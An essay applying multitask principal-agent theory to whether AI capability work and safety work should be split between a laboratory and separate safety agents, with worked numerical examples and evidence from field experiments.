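# Separating capability work and safety work between different agents

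## How rewards for capability work draw effort away from safety work

Organisations that build advanced AI models need both capability work and safety work. Capability work makes a model better at tasks such as writing software or answering scientific questions. Safety work is the effort to find and reduce the ways the model could cause harm. Usually one laboratory does both with the same staff and computing power. Under task separation, two different agents would do the two tasks, each with its own contract and reward. The idea comes from the economics of organisation, where it addresses a problem that arises when one party must do both easily measured and hard-to-measure work. If only the easily measured work brings in money, the party tends to neglect the rest.

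Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. The principal cannot fully see the agent's effort. Suppose a government pays a private laboratory to train a frontier model, meaning one at the limit of what current systems can do. The government, or public funder, is the principal, and the laboratory, or capability developer, is the agent. The funder sees the finished model, its test scores and its delivery date, but not how many good engineers looked for dangerous behaviour or how hard they looked. It therefore has to tie pay to what it can see. Incentive strength is the amount by which an agent's pay rises with measured performance. It is zero under a flat fee and may be high under a contract that adds a million dollars for every extra point on a test.

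### What a funder can measure

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The score comes back quickly, a third party can repeat the test, and a contract can tie payment to a particular score. A delivery date is even easier to check. Avoided accidents are much harder to measure. When a model causes no disaster in its first year, the funder cannot tell whether the laboratory prevented one or was lucky. A serious failure may also come long after the final payment, and the victims may be people outside the contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace.

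Paying for scores on safety benchmarks instead might not work well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests with the same broad aim rank the models alike. For capability aims such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings correlate consistently. For several safety aims, including refusing harmful requests and avoiding bias, the correlations are often near zero or negative, so a laboratory could do well on one test of bias and badly on another. Rankings on one widely reported bias test followed those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests, so a bonus for that score would partly pay for capability a second time.

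The paper warns against reading the weak correlations as proof of bad tests, since safety may have many dimensions that no single ranking captures. That explanation does not help a funder much, because the funder would have to list the dimensions in the contract and would reward only the ones it had thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for known risks defined in advance. About 79% reduce safety to a pass rate, and only 36 distinguish between levels of severity. Pay based on such a pass rate could treat a mildly offensive answer and a usable weapon design as one failure each.

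A South Korean government project closely resembles the running case. Private laboratories compete in stages to build a national AI model, and those that score well advance to the next stage. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) reports the full second-stage scores, which the science ministry published in August 2026. Of 100 points, benchmarks carried 40, a panel of experts 35 and user ratings 25. Safety and "social safety" were two of eight areas in a single test worth 15 points, so if the areas were weighted equally, the two together were worth just under 4 points. The best and worst teams finished only 0.7 points apart on that test, compared with 4.1 points on the commercial capability index, which was worth 25. The teams may still have worked hard on safety, but they would have lost few points if they had not.

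Motif Technologies, which came last and lost its place, filed an objection. It pointed to its score of 47 on the capability index, the highest of the four teams, and asked the ministry to explain the expert and user marks that had outweighed it, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026). This suggests why public funders lean on capability scores, since a funder that relies on judgement has to defend its decision when a losing team has a higher score.

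### A bonus on one task and its effect on the other

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what a principal should do in this position. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills and higher-order thinking, when a standardised test measures only the basic skills. The laboratory, like the teacher, divides its effort between two tasks, capability work, t₁, and safety work, t₂, at a private cost C(t₁, t₂). The funder gains B(t₁, t₂) from the two efforts but observes only a capability score, equal to t₁ plus random error. It pays a fixed sum plus an amount a₁, the incentive strength, for each point of the score.

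The laboratory raises its capability effort until a little more would cost it a₁. Safety effort earns no bonus, so the laboratory does only as much of it as its staff will do without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that this amount is above zero, because people take some pleasure in work up to a limit. If the funder raises a₁, the laboratory does more capability work, which uses up time, people and chips. Each remaining hour of safety work then has a higher opportunity cost, because the laboratory gives up the larger bonus that hour could have earned. The laboratory therefore cuts its safety work, even though the pay for that work hasn't changed. This is effort substitution, in which an agent moves time, staff or computing power from a poorly rewarded task to a better rewarded one.

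The best bonus is the one that makes the joint gain of funder and laboratory as large as possible, after subtracting the cost of effort and the cost of risk. The paper gives it as formula (7):

a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

Here B₁ is the funder's gain from one more unit of capability effort, and B₂ is the gain from one more unit of safety effort. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast the marginal costs of capability work and safety work rise as the laboratory does more of each. C₁₂ measures how much an extra unit of capability work adds to the marginal cost of safety work. The laboratory's risk aversion is r, and s² is the variance of the random error in the score.

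The numerator is the funder's net gain when the bonus draws out one more unit of capability effort. The funder gains B₁, but the laboratory drops C₁₂/C₂₂ units of safety effort, which loses the funder B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. The denominator accounts for risk. A noisy score makes the laboratory's income uncertain, so the laboratory wants compensation, and a weaker bonus keeps that compensation down. The inner bracket is how much the bonus must rise to draw out one more unit of capability effort, given that the laboratory can cut safety effort to make room.

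Suppose, for illustration, that C₁₁, C₂₂, B₁ and the product r·s² all equal 1. If the two tasks do not compete inside the laboratory (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus is 0.5, however much the funder values safety. If they compete moderately (C₁₂ = 0.5), the best bonus falls to about 0.29 when the funder values both efforts equally, and to zero when it values safety effort twice as much. If the funder values safety even more, the formula gives a negative bonus, meaning that the funder should charge the laboratory for high scores. But a negative bonus is of little use if the laboratory can lower its measured performance without effort, and Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that zero can be the best choice in such cases. Competition between the tasks also lowers the formula's denominator. At C₁₂ = 0.5, a funder with no interest in safety should therefore pay 0.57, more than the 0.5 it would pay if the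 tasks did not compete, because a laboratory that can shift effort away from safety responds more readily to a bonus on capability.

The capability bonus therefore depends on the sign of C₁₂. If doing one kind of work lowers the laboratory's cost of doing the other, C₁₂ is negative and the formula gives a stronger bonus on capability, since safety effort would rise along with it. The funder's opinion that capability and safety go well together does not change this, because the formula includes interactions in the laboratory's costs but not in the funder's benefits. Where both tasks draw on the same scarce engineers and chips, a positive C₁₂ is the natural assumption. Theorists of competition between laboratories usually make a similar one, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the trade-off between computing power and safety among the field's familiar mechanisms.

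### When the best bonus is none

Formula (7) holds only while the laboratory does some of both kinds of work. Holmstrom and Milgrom cover a more severe case in their Proposition 1, using the example of a homeowner who hires a builder. Home-remodelling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and such a bonus would be easy to write. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because the builder's courtesy and attention to detail are hard to measure, and a bonus for speed would reduce both.

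In the running case, the assumptions are that the laboratory can divide its effort between the two tasks, that its cost depends only on the total, and that it will willingly supply some total amount of effort for a flat fee. The funder can measure capability, perhaps imperfectly, but cannot measure safety effort at all. Safety is also essential, meaning that the model is worth nothing to the funder if safety effort is zero. Under these assumptions, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus.

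The proof compares the possible bonuses for capability work. With no bonus, the laboratory receives a flat fee and does as much work as it is willing to do. It gains nothing by favoring one kind of work, so it divides its effort as the funder instructs, and the funder gets some of each. With a positive bonus, however small, the laboratory earns more for the same amount of work by moving an hour from safety to capability. It therefore moves every hour, safety effort falls to zero and the model is worthless. With a negative bonus, capability effort falls to zero, and the funder again does worse than under the flat fee. Older theory explained weak incentives by the agent's wish for a steady income, but here even an agent indifferent to risk should get a flat fee, because any bonus leads it to neglect either safety or capability.

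The all-or-nothing result comes from the assumption that researchers can move hours freely between the tasks. If some researchers are good at safety work and poor at anything else, formula (7) fits better, and the best bonus may be small but not zero. *Proposition 1* also does not cover cases where the funder can partly measure safety, which are more common.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that a flat fee does not leave a laboratory indifferent between capability and safety work if it keeps the right to sell the model. Customers will still pay for capability, whatever the funder's contract says. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a laboratory that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar contrast in fast food. Managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus on sales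 or profit, while franchisees, who own their outlets, hand over at most 10% of sales in royalties and keep the rest. A private laboratory that sells its model while under public contract looks more like a franchisee than a salaried manager.

Some AI researchers know this result from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which treats the AI system as the agent and its reward specification as the contract. In the running example here, the agent is the laboratory, and the concern is how it uses its staff and budgets.

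### Evidence from factories and company accounts

The theory predicts the direction of effort substitution but not its size. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Chinese factories. The researchers offered workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors, without the workers' knowledge, to check quality. The working-paper version gives the sample as 126 workers and more than 2,200 data points. Workers did give up quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base pay was a flat rate. Workers on piece rates may already have shifted towards quantity before the experiment. If so, a laboratory that already faces strong commercial rewards might change little when a public funder adds or removes a bonus of its own.

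In another study, the neglected task was safety itself. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared workplace injury records with the profits that stock analysts had forecast for each firm. A forecast is a precisely measured target, and missing it can lower a firm's share price. eBay's fell 22% after the company missed a forecast by one cent, according to the researchers' own summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Firms that met or just beat their forecasts had significantly higher injury rates than firms that missed or comfortably beat them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives the difference as 5% to 15% in the periods of greatest pressure. The same firms showed heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, as would be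 expected if effort had shifted from safety to profits. The study is observational, so firms that land just on target may differ in other ways too. Workplace injuries are also officially recorded, unlike most harms from AI.

I would not use either result to estimate the size of the effect in an AI laboratory, where many safety researchers care about the work for its own sake.

 The direction of the effect is better supported than its magnitude.

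### Weaker rewards or separate agents

In remarks reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström advised, "Don't incentivize competing tasks." He cited the Gulf oil spill as a case where strong rewards for output may have led to compromises on safety.

The funder can weaken the reward for capability, which lowers the opportunity cost of safety work. But the funder then gets only the capability effort that the laboratory supplies willingly, and the laboratory can still earn the market's reward for capability. Alternatively, the funder can split the tasks between agents, as a school might have one teacher drill basic skills and another teach higher-order thinking. The laboratory keeps its strong capability bonus, while the safety agent receives a separate payment and no capability bonus, so it gives up no reward by spending time on safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom develop this second option into a rule for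 grouping tasks by how easily the principal can measure them. Splitting the tasks removes the incentive to favor the better-paid one, but it does not make safety easier to measure, and the funder may still struggle to tell a diligent safety agent from an idle one.

Several kinds of agent could take on the safety work. An in-house safety team is made up of the developer's own staff, with a separate job and budget for safety. A safety contractor is an outside organisation that does or checks safety work, and some laboratories already have agreements with such contractors. A government tester is a public body that tests models with its own staff.

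## Grouping tasks by how well they can be measured

Whichever kind of agent does the safety work, the funder still has to decide which tasks belong in which job. Holmstrom and Milgrom study this choice with two agents who are identical at the start, so any difference between their jobs comes from incentives, not talent. The principal may assign each of many small tasks to either agent or to both. The principal's gain from a task and the score on it depend only on the two agents' combined hours on that task. Each task has its own score with its own random error, and the errors are unrelated. As in the builder example, an agent's cost depends only on the total hours that agent works.

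Holmstrom and Milgrom fix the hours spent on each task and the hours each agent works, then look for the cheapest way to get those hours. The cost of effort is then the same however the principal assigns the tasks, and only the cost of risk can change. For one task, the compensation an agent needs for bearing the risk of a noisy score is ½·r·a²·s², where a is the bonus per point, and r and s² are the risk aversion and error variance from formula (7). Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples this compensation.

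### One responsible agent for each task

According to Proposition 5, the principal should never make two agents responsible for the same task. An agent is responsible for a task if part of the agent's pay depends on the task's score.

Suppose an hour of work raises a score by one point. An agent will divide time as the principal wishes only if the bonus per point equals the cost of one more hour, whether the agent does the whole task or a tenth of it. Two agents who share a task therefore both need the full bonus, and the principal compensates both for the same random error.

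The proof starts from any arrangement with shared tasks and improves on it. The principal sorts the shared tasks into two groups, so that the first group needs exactly the hours the first agent was spending on shared tasks. The first agent takes that group, the second agent takes the other, and the bonuses on the tasks they keep stay the same. Every task still gets the same hours, and both agents work as long as before, so the old bonuses still induce the right effort. But neither agent's pay now depends on the other's group, so the total cost of risk falls. For example, with two tasks, a bonus of 1, and r and s² both equal to 1, the cost of risk is 2 if the agents share both tasks and 1 if each agent takes one.

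For the funder, this is an argument against paying both the laboratory and a safety contractor according to the same safety score. It is a weaker argument against having two parties look for the same dangers. In the model, a second agent adds only what more hours from the first would add, but a second team of testers may notice what the first team overlooked. Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that the result changes when measurement errors are correlated. If two contractors test similar models and both models turn out unusually hard to test, the funder can compare the contractors with each other so that their pay depends less on bad luck.

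### Putting the hard-to-measure tasks together

*Proposition 6* concerns which tasks to give each agent. If agent A works fewer hours in total than agent B, an extra hour is less of a burden for A, so A needs a smaller bonus. Every task would therefore carry a lower cost of risk if A did it, but A's hours are limited. The principal should give A the tasks with the noisiest scores, where a smaller bonus saves the most.

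Suppose r is 1, A needs a bonus of 1, and B needs a bonus of 2. There are two tasks of equal length, a clear one with an error variance of 1 and a noisy one with an error variance of 4. If A takes the noisy task and B takes the clear one, the cost of risk is 2 for each agent, or 4 in all. If they swap, the cost is 0.5 for A and 8 for B, or 8.5 in all.

To prove the general case, Holmstrom and Milgrom first let the principal divide each task between the agents in any proportion, which makes the assignment a linear problem. In the solution, an hour of each agent's time has a price, and A's price is higher because A is in demand for every task. Each task goes to the agent for whom the price of the time plus the cost of risk is lower. Unless the two totals are equal, the whole task goes to one agent, so allowing tasks to be divided doesn't change the answer. All tasks above a certain level of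 noise go to A and all tasks below it go to B, where noise is the error variance relative to how strongly effort moves the score, per hour that the task takes.

*Proposition 7* shows why the principal gains from giving identical agents different hours whenever some tasks are harder to measure than others. At equal hours, both agents need the same bonus, and it makes no difference which agent does which tasks. The principal can give A the noisy tasks and then move a little work from A to B. B's cost of effort rises by about as much as A's falls, because an extra hour cost them both the same. But A now needs a smaller bonus on the noisy tasks and B a larger one on the clear tasks, so the total cost of risk goes down.

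Holmstrom and Milgrom mention that another economist, Minahan, reached a similar result by a different argument. His model has two tasks that are easy to measure and two that are hard to measure, and the principal can reward only the sum of an agent's scores. There, too, it is better not to give one agent both kinds of task.

In the running example, the laboratory is agent B, which has a strong bonus for capability, and the safety agent is agent A, which has a weak bonus. If nobody can measure safety work, the safety agent receives only a fixed wage, with no bonus.

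### What the funder gains in a simple case

The following invented numbers show where the gain comes from. Each agent willingly works 4 hours, and t hours beyond that cost the agent t²/2. The value to the funder is total capability hours multiplied by total safety hours, so a model with no safety work is worth nothing. The funder can measure capability hours with some error but can't measure safety hours. Risk aversion multiplied by the error variance equals 1, so a bonus of a costs a²/2 in risk. Net value excludes wages because they only move money from the funder to the agents.

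| Arrangement | Capability hours | Safety hours | Value | Cost of effort and risk | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two generalists, fixed wages | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Two generalists, capability bonus of 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Two specialists, fixed wages | 4 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Two specialists, capability bonus of 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 4 | 20 |

On fixed wages, two generalists split the 8 hours they are willing to work equally between capability and safety, as the funder asks, and produce a value of 4 × 4 = 16. Any bonus for capability, however small, reduces their safety hours to zero, for the reason given in *Proposition 1*. With specialists, the capability agent responds to a bonus of 2 by working until the disutility of another hour reaches 2, which happens at 6 hours. The safety agent gets no bonus and still works 4 hours. The value is 6 × 4 = 24, or 20 after subtracting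 2 for the extra effort and 2 for the risk.

The gain from separation comes from the bonus, which the funder can now offer without losing safety hours. Without the bonus, separation adds nothing here, because specialists on fixed wages produce the same 16 as generalists. The gain is larger when the capability score is more accurate. If the score had no error, the best bonus would be 4 and the net value would be 24.

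The gain from separation also depends heavily on how many hours the safety agent willingly works. If a safety specialist willingly worked only 3 hours, while generalists would still have given 4 each, the specialists would produce a net 14.25 even with the best bonus for capability. That is less than the generalists produce on fixed wages. The break-even point is about 3.3 hours, so losing roughly a sixth of the safety agent's hours cancels the benefit of separation. Hand-off loss, the share of safety effort wasted because an outsider knows the system less well or learns of problems late, would have the same effect as missing hours.

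### How far a bonus displaces other work

In the example, generalists with a bonus abandon safety completely, but real workers' responses are less clear-cut. The factory experiment by Hong and colleagues is the closest test of the theory, because the researchers could see the neglected work and the managers could not. Five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian let the researchers offer a bonus for hourly output above a target, which was on average 24% above normal output. After an initial period without a bonus, half the workers had the offer for about a day while the rest received only a letter of encouragement. Then the groups swapped. The factories normally inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made them, so workers had little reason to fear that anyone would trace a defect to them.

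The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with encouragement alone, according to the 2015 working paper. For workers whose base pay was a flat wage, output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. The bonuses were about 40% of base pay.

Other experiments have found much less displacement, and the difference may lie in what managers can see. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier bonus experiment by Hossain and List in one of the same factories, in which managers could observe the quality of the work and quality did not suffer. They also cite trials of performance pay for teachers in Kenya and India that found no harm to unrewarded measures. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012), workers on piece rates produced better quality than workers on a flat wage. A funder who sees little of a laboratory's safety effort is more like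 the factory managers who could not trace defects, so I would give the Fujian result more weight than these exceptions.

A bonus can also shift effort among the tasks it is meant to encourage. *When the Going Gets Tough, Do the Incentivized Get Going?* (2026) reports a six-week field experiment in a company's live-chat service. The company offered staff a bonus for resolving cases it classed as difficult, but not for easy ones. Customer satisfaction rose by 5.8% on average for the difficult cases, but fell by 24.3% for the very hardest of them. It rose by 8.5% for the easy cases. The researchers attribute this to staff putting their effort where a bonus seemed within reach and neglecting the cases where it did not.

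This finding matters if the funder pays the safety agent by results. A bonus for each confirmed flaw in a model could draw testers towards flaws they are confident of finding and away from rare ones that are hard to trigger, which would recreate the original problem within the safety job.

### How well the assumptions fit AI development

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the principal can divide the work in any way, which they acknowledge "exaggerates the principal's ability to group tasks". For example, a factory worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed, in which case the principal cannot assign attention to detail to a second worker.

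*The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared similar bus routes in Santiago, Chile, where some drivers were paid per passenger and others earned a fixed wage. Passengers waited 13% less for the drivers paid per passenger, but those drivers had 67% more accidents per kilometre. In a survey for an earlier version of the paper (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2005), 63% of per-passenger drivers said they always tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling together. The researchers did not assign the pay schemes, so the two groups of drivers may have differed in other ways. Either way, a bus company that wants both speed and safety can't assign them to different drivers.

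Some safety work in AI development consists of doing the development itself carefully. An engineer who rushes the checks on training data may make the model less safe, and an outside contractor can't be careful on the engineer's behalf. A contractor could more easily take over testing a finished model for dangerous abilities. It is less obvious where to place alignment work, which tries to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend.

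The model's tasks are also very small, while a laboratory may have a few very large ones, such as a single long training run. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that when tasks are large and vary in size, the need to even out workloads may reverse some of their conclusions.

The theory assumes identical agents to isolate the effect of incentives, but that assumption is false here. The laboratory that trained a model knows more about it than outsiders do. But people who care about safety are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so a specialist may willingly work more hours than an average engineer would.

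In the model, the two agents also can't help or obstruct each other or make a private bargain. In practice, a safety contractor has to ask the laboratory for access to its AI system and explanations of how it works, and the laboratory would usually prefer a favourable report. The laboratory could make the contractor's work slow and unpleasant without breaking any agreement, or offer future business in return for a softer finding. Propositions 5 and 6 don't protect the funder against either.

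The remaining assumption, that an agent on a fixed wage works willingly, matters most in the numerical example and is the hardest for a funder to check.

### What motivates a safety agent on a fixed wage

Giving safety work to a separate agent keeps the capability bonus from drawing hours away from it, but the results of safety work are still hard to measure. How much the safety agent does for a fixed wage therefore depends on things outside the contract.

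Workers on a fixed wage sometimes put in little effort. Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, studied community health workers in Pakistan who had secure jobs and flat pay. They were required to visit every household in their area each month, but managers did not monitor the visits. In the control group, only 35.3% of randomly surveyed households had received a visit in the previous month. These workers had chosen a job with an obvious social purpose, so a funder should not assume that safety staff will work hard merely because their work is important.

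Khan then tested ways of changing this in a randomised trial across 710 communities. Some workers could earn a bonus of up to 2.9% of their monthly salary for visiting more households. Others attended three monthly sessions about the health service's mission, where they watched a video of the district's health officer and discussed what the mission meant to them. A third group received both. The table shows the changes relative to workers who received neither. The last column is an index of other duties, such as checks on pregnant women and children, measured in standard deviations.

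| What the workers received | Change in share of households visited | Change in other duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for visits | +9.7 percentage points | No discernible change |
| Mission sessions | +5.7 percentage points | +0.125 |
| Both | +7.1 percentage points | +0.135 |

The bonus increased visits more than the sessions did, but only the sessions improved the work that nobody was paying for. The sessions came with a refresher course in practical skills, but workers who took that course without the discussion of the mission did not improve significantly, which suggests that the sessions worked by motivating workers rather than training them. The sessions are the more relevant treatment for a safety agent whose whole job resembles the last column. Their effect was moderate, though, and AI safety specialists may already be so committed that talks about the mission would add little.

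Reputation can also keep an agent working if others can tell who did the work. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment by Chetty, Saez and Sándor in which an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time. The referees became faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. A funder could use this by publishing safety findings under the names of the people or organisations that produced them. The safety agent's reputation would then suffer if another team later found a danger it had missed, though this threat is weaker for dangers that may take years to appear.

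The funder can also limit what else the safety agent does. Holmstrom and Milgrom also model an agent who divides time between the principal's task and private business that benefits only the agent. The weaker the bonus on the principal's task, the more private business the principal should forbid, because less of the agent's pay depends on doing the task. They use this to explain why electronics firms tend to sell through their own employees when individual sales are hard to measure and through independent representatives otherwise. A firm may find it easier to stop employees than independent representatives from selling other companies' products. By the same reasoning, a safety contractor on a fixed fee should face stricter limits on outside work than the laboratory does, especially on capability work for other laboratories.

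Professional norms complicate the case for separation. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) adds moral standards to a model of job design. Workers in the model have a view of how they ought to divide their time, and they become less satisfied the further they depart from it. This makes them less inclined to chase whatever raises their measured performance, so the firm has less reason to split the job. The professional pride that would keep a safety specialist working on a fixed wage might therefore also lead a generalist to keep doing safety work despite a bonus for capability work.

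Khan's third group behaved in this way. Workers with both the bonus and the mission sessions did more of the unpaid duties and made fewer of the paid visits than workers with the bonus alone, so they gave up some of the bonus money. But the bonus was worth at most 2.9% of a month's salary, and a laboratory's reward for a more capable model may be proportionally far larger. Separation is most useful where people care enough about safety to work on it for a fixed wage, but not enough to turn down a large reward for other work.

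## When two agents are better than one, and when one is better

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, capability work and safety work interfere with each other only because they use up the same hours, and Propositions 5 and 6 show how to divide the work in that case. Real tasks can interfere in other ways, and depending on how they do, the funder may do better with two agents or with one.

### Three kinds of conflict

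The mildest conflict between capability work and safety work is over engineers' time. An engineer who spends the week speeding up a training run cannot spend it looking for dangerous behaviour, but the faster run doesn't make that behaviour harder to find. The laboratory could ease the problem by hiring another engineer.

More staff would not solve a direct conflict, where effort or success in one task makes success in the other less likely or makes effort on it less effective. Suppose a laboratory makes a model faster by letting it reason in a compressed form that people cannot read. Safety staff who look for warning signs in the model's written reasoning will then miss more of them, however much time they have.

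In self-review, an agent judges work that it did or is rewarded for. The engineers who built a filter that blocks questions about weapons may have plenty of time to test it, and testing does the filter no harm. But every hole they find is evidence that they made a mistake, and may delay a release that would earn them a bonus.

### Why an agent that cannot pay a fine earns a rent

Much of the later work on direct conflict replaces Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that agents dislike risk with the assumption that they have too little money to pay a fine when they fail. A small safety contractor fits that description. The funder can only reward its successes, and because some successes come by luck, the reward has to include a rent, which is pay beyond what would compensate the contractor for its effort.

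Suppose effort costs the agent 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. The bonus for success must be at least 1/(0.8 − 0.4) = 2.5, or the agent will prefer to do nothing. With a bonus of 2.5, an agent who makes the effort expects to receive 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, which leaves a rent of 1 after the cost of effort. In general, the rent equals the bonus multiplied by the chance of success without effort.

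A funder would not need to leave a rent to a wealthy laboratory, because the laboratory could put down a deposit and lose it if the work failed. The arguments about rent in this section therefore apply mainly to agents with few assets.

### Evidence for and against a release

The best-known argument for two agents comes from *Advocates* (1999), in which Dewatripont and Tirole ask why courts hear two opposing lawyers instead of having one neutral investigator look at both sides. In their model, the agents' pay can depend on the final decision but not on how hard they searched or what they found.

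Suppose the funder must decide who may use a new model. By default, only approved customers get access. The funder would withhold the model if there were evidence of unexpected danger, and open it to everyone if there were evidence of unexpected robustness. If both kinds of evidence turn up, they cancel out and the default stands. Searching for either kind costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4.

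A single evaluator earns a bonus whenever the funder departs from the default. Searching for only one kind of evidence gives the evaluator a 0.4 chance of the bonus. Searching for both raises the chance to only 0.48, because finding both leaves the default in place and earns nothing. The second search costs 1 and adds 0.08 to the chance of a bonus, so the bonus must be 12.5 to make that search worthwhile. The evaluator then expects to receive 6 for work that costs 2. If each search succeeded at least half the time, searching for both kinds would not raise the chance of a bonus, and no such bonus would induce the evaluator to do it. A bonus for keeping the default would not help much, because the default also stands when the evaluator has done nothing.

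Now suppose the funder hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus if the funder withholds the model and another who earns it if the funder opens the model. Each gets the bonus when their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which has probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. A bonus of about 4.17 is enough to make each search, and the funder expects to pay 2 in total instead of 6. The advocates earn no rent because an advocate who does not search never gets the bonus.

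The argument for advocates is weaker if the funder can check the evidence and pay for each finding directly, but part of it may still hold. *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that reward the information provided, and finds that partisan agents cost less than impartial ones, especially when they argue opposite sides. All of this assumes the two sides make no private deal.

A laboratory that reviews its own model has a stake in the result, because it profits from a release. Suppose a search for a serious flaw costs 1 and finds one with a probability of 0.3. An outsider would need a bonus of about 3.33 per flaw found to make the search worthwhile. A laboratory that would lose 10 from the resulting delay would need about 13.33, because the bonus also has to cover that loss. The laboratory would then earn more from a flawed model than from a clean one, so it could profit by leaving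 a flaw for its own testers to find. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, likewise notes that conflicting tasks create incentives for sabotage. Having an outside agent look for reasons against release avoids the extra bonus.

But the opposing sides may have unequal stakes. *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents* (Kusterer, 2014) includes a model, written with Wambach and Gössl, in which merging firms look for evidence for their merger and a regulator looks for evidence against it. The firms gain much more from winning than the regulator's staff do, and they search on all three topics that the evidence covers. If the stakes are unequal enough, there is an equilibrium in which the regulator does not search at all, so the judge hears only the firms' side.

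In that model, the judge can sometimes make better decisions by accepting evidence on only two of the three topics, because the regulator can then match the firms' efforts. A funder that hears from a rich laboratory and a small safety contractor might copy this rule. But the danger could lie in the excluded topic, so paying the contractor more for a successful objection would usually seem wiser.

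### An experiment with conflicting tasks

Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting tasks and moral hazard*, tested whether people are reluctant to work on two tasks that undermine each other. In their experiment, 474 students at the University of Cologne each played a single round for real money. Some acted as merchants with two products to sell, each worth 15 euros. The others acted as sales representatives, who could promote a product at a cost of 2 euros. Merchants could not see who had promoted what, but could offer wages that depended on which products were sold.

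Without promotion, each product had a 40% chance of being sold, and promotion added 50 percentage points. In the treatments with conflict, promoting one product also lowered the other's chance by 30 points. Merchants had either one representative for both products or a separate representative for each.

With conflict, a single representative who promotes both products raises the chance of selling both from 16% to only 36%, at a cost of 4 euros. The lowest wage that makes this worthwhile is 20 euros for a double sale, or 7.20 euros on average. Two separate representatives need less incentive, because one who doesn't promote while the other does has only a 10% chance of a sale. Without conflict, a single representative is cheaper, because one reward for a double sale motivates both promotions.

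The table shows the theoretical cost of getting both products promoted, calculated from Kusterer's formulas, and what happened in the experiment.

| Treatment | Lowest expected pay for both promotions (euros) | Groups with both promotions | Merchant's average profit (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One representative, conflict | 7.20 | 36.7% | 7.50 |
| Two representatives, conflict | 4.17 | 75.0% | 7.20 |
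| One representative, no conflict | 4.98 | 87.7% | 14.30 |
| Two representatives, no conflict | 7.20 | 70.0% | 10.70 |

As predicted, single representatives with conflicting tasks promoted both products much less often than representatives in any other treatment, and the differences were statistically significant. They promoted neither product in 23.3% of cases. Even a mild conflict can favour two agents. With the experiment's other numbers unchanged, two representatives become cheaper than one once promoting one product lowers the other's chance of sale by about 7 percentage points.

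But the merchants didn't profit from the additional effort. Under conflict, their average profit was slightly lower with two representatives than with one, though the difference was not significant. A second promotion under conflict raises the expected number of sales only from 1 to 1.2, which is worth 3 euros to the merchant before wages. The merchants also offered more total pay to two representatives than to one.

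Many single representatives also worked harder than their own interest required. Forty-five received an offer that the researchers classed as fair, but they would have earned the most by doing nothing. Six did nothing, 21 promoted one product and 18 promoted both. Generous pay may similarly persuade a laboratory's staff to do safety work that costs them part of a bonus, although the students in the experiment had only a few euros at stake.

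The merchants could see whether each product had been sold, but a funder often cannot tell whether safety work has succeeded. The experiment therefore supports giving conflicting tasks to different agents when the results of both are visible, as with making a model faster and making it pass a fixed safety test.

### Why one agent can be better for tasks done in sequence

The sales representatives chose their efforts at the same time. But AI projects often proceed in stages, and the agent who does the later work may know how the earlier work turned out. *Job design with conflicting tasks reconsidered* (Schmitz, 2013) shows that hiring one agent can then be cheaper than hiring two because the tasks conflict.

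For example, a team builds safeguards into a model, and after the release a team monitors how people use it. The safeguard work succeeds if the model passes an outside test, and the monitoring succeeds if a year goes by without a serious incident. The funder can observe both results but not the effort behind them. As before, effort costs 1 in each stage, and effort on the safeguards raises their chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8.

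Monitoring effort is less effective when the safeguards succeed. If the safeguards fail, monitoring raises the chance of a clean year from 0.4 to 0.8. If they succeed, monitoring raises it only from 0.6 to 0.8. In Schmitz's terms, this means the two tasks conflict, even though everyone would welcome success with the safeguards.

| Result of the safeguard work | Chance of a clean year without monitoring | Chance with monitoring | Bonus for a clean year | Monitors' rent |
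|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1 |
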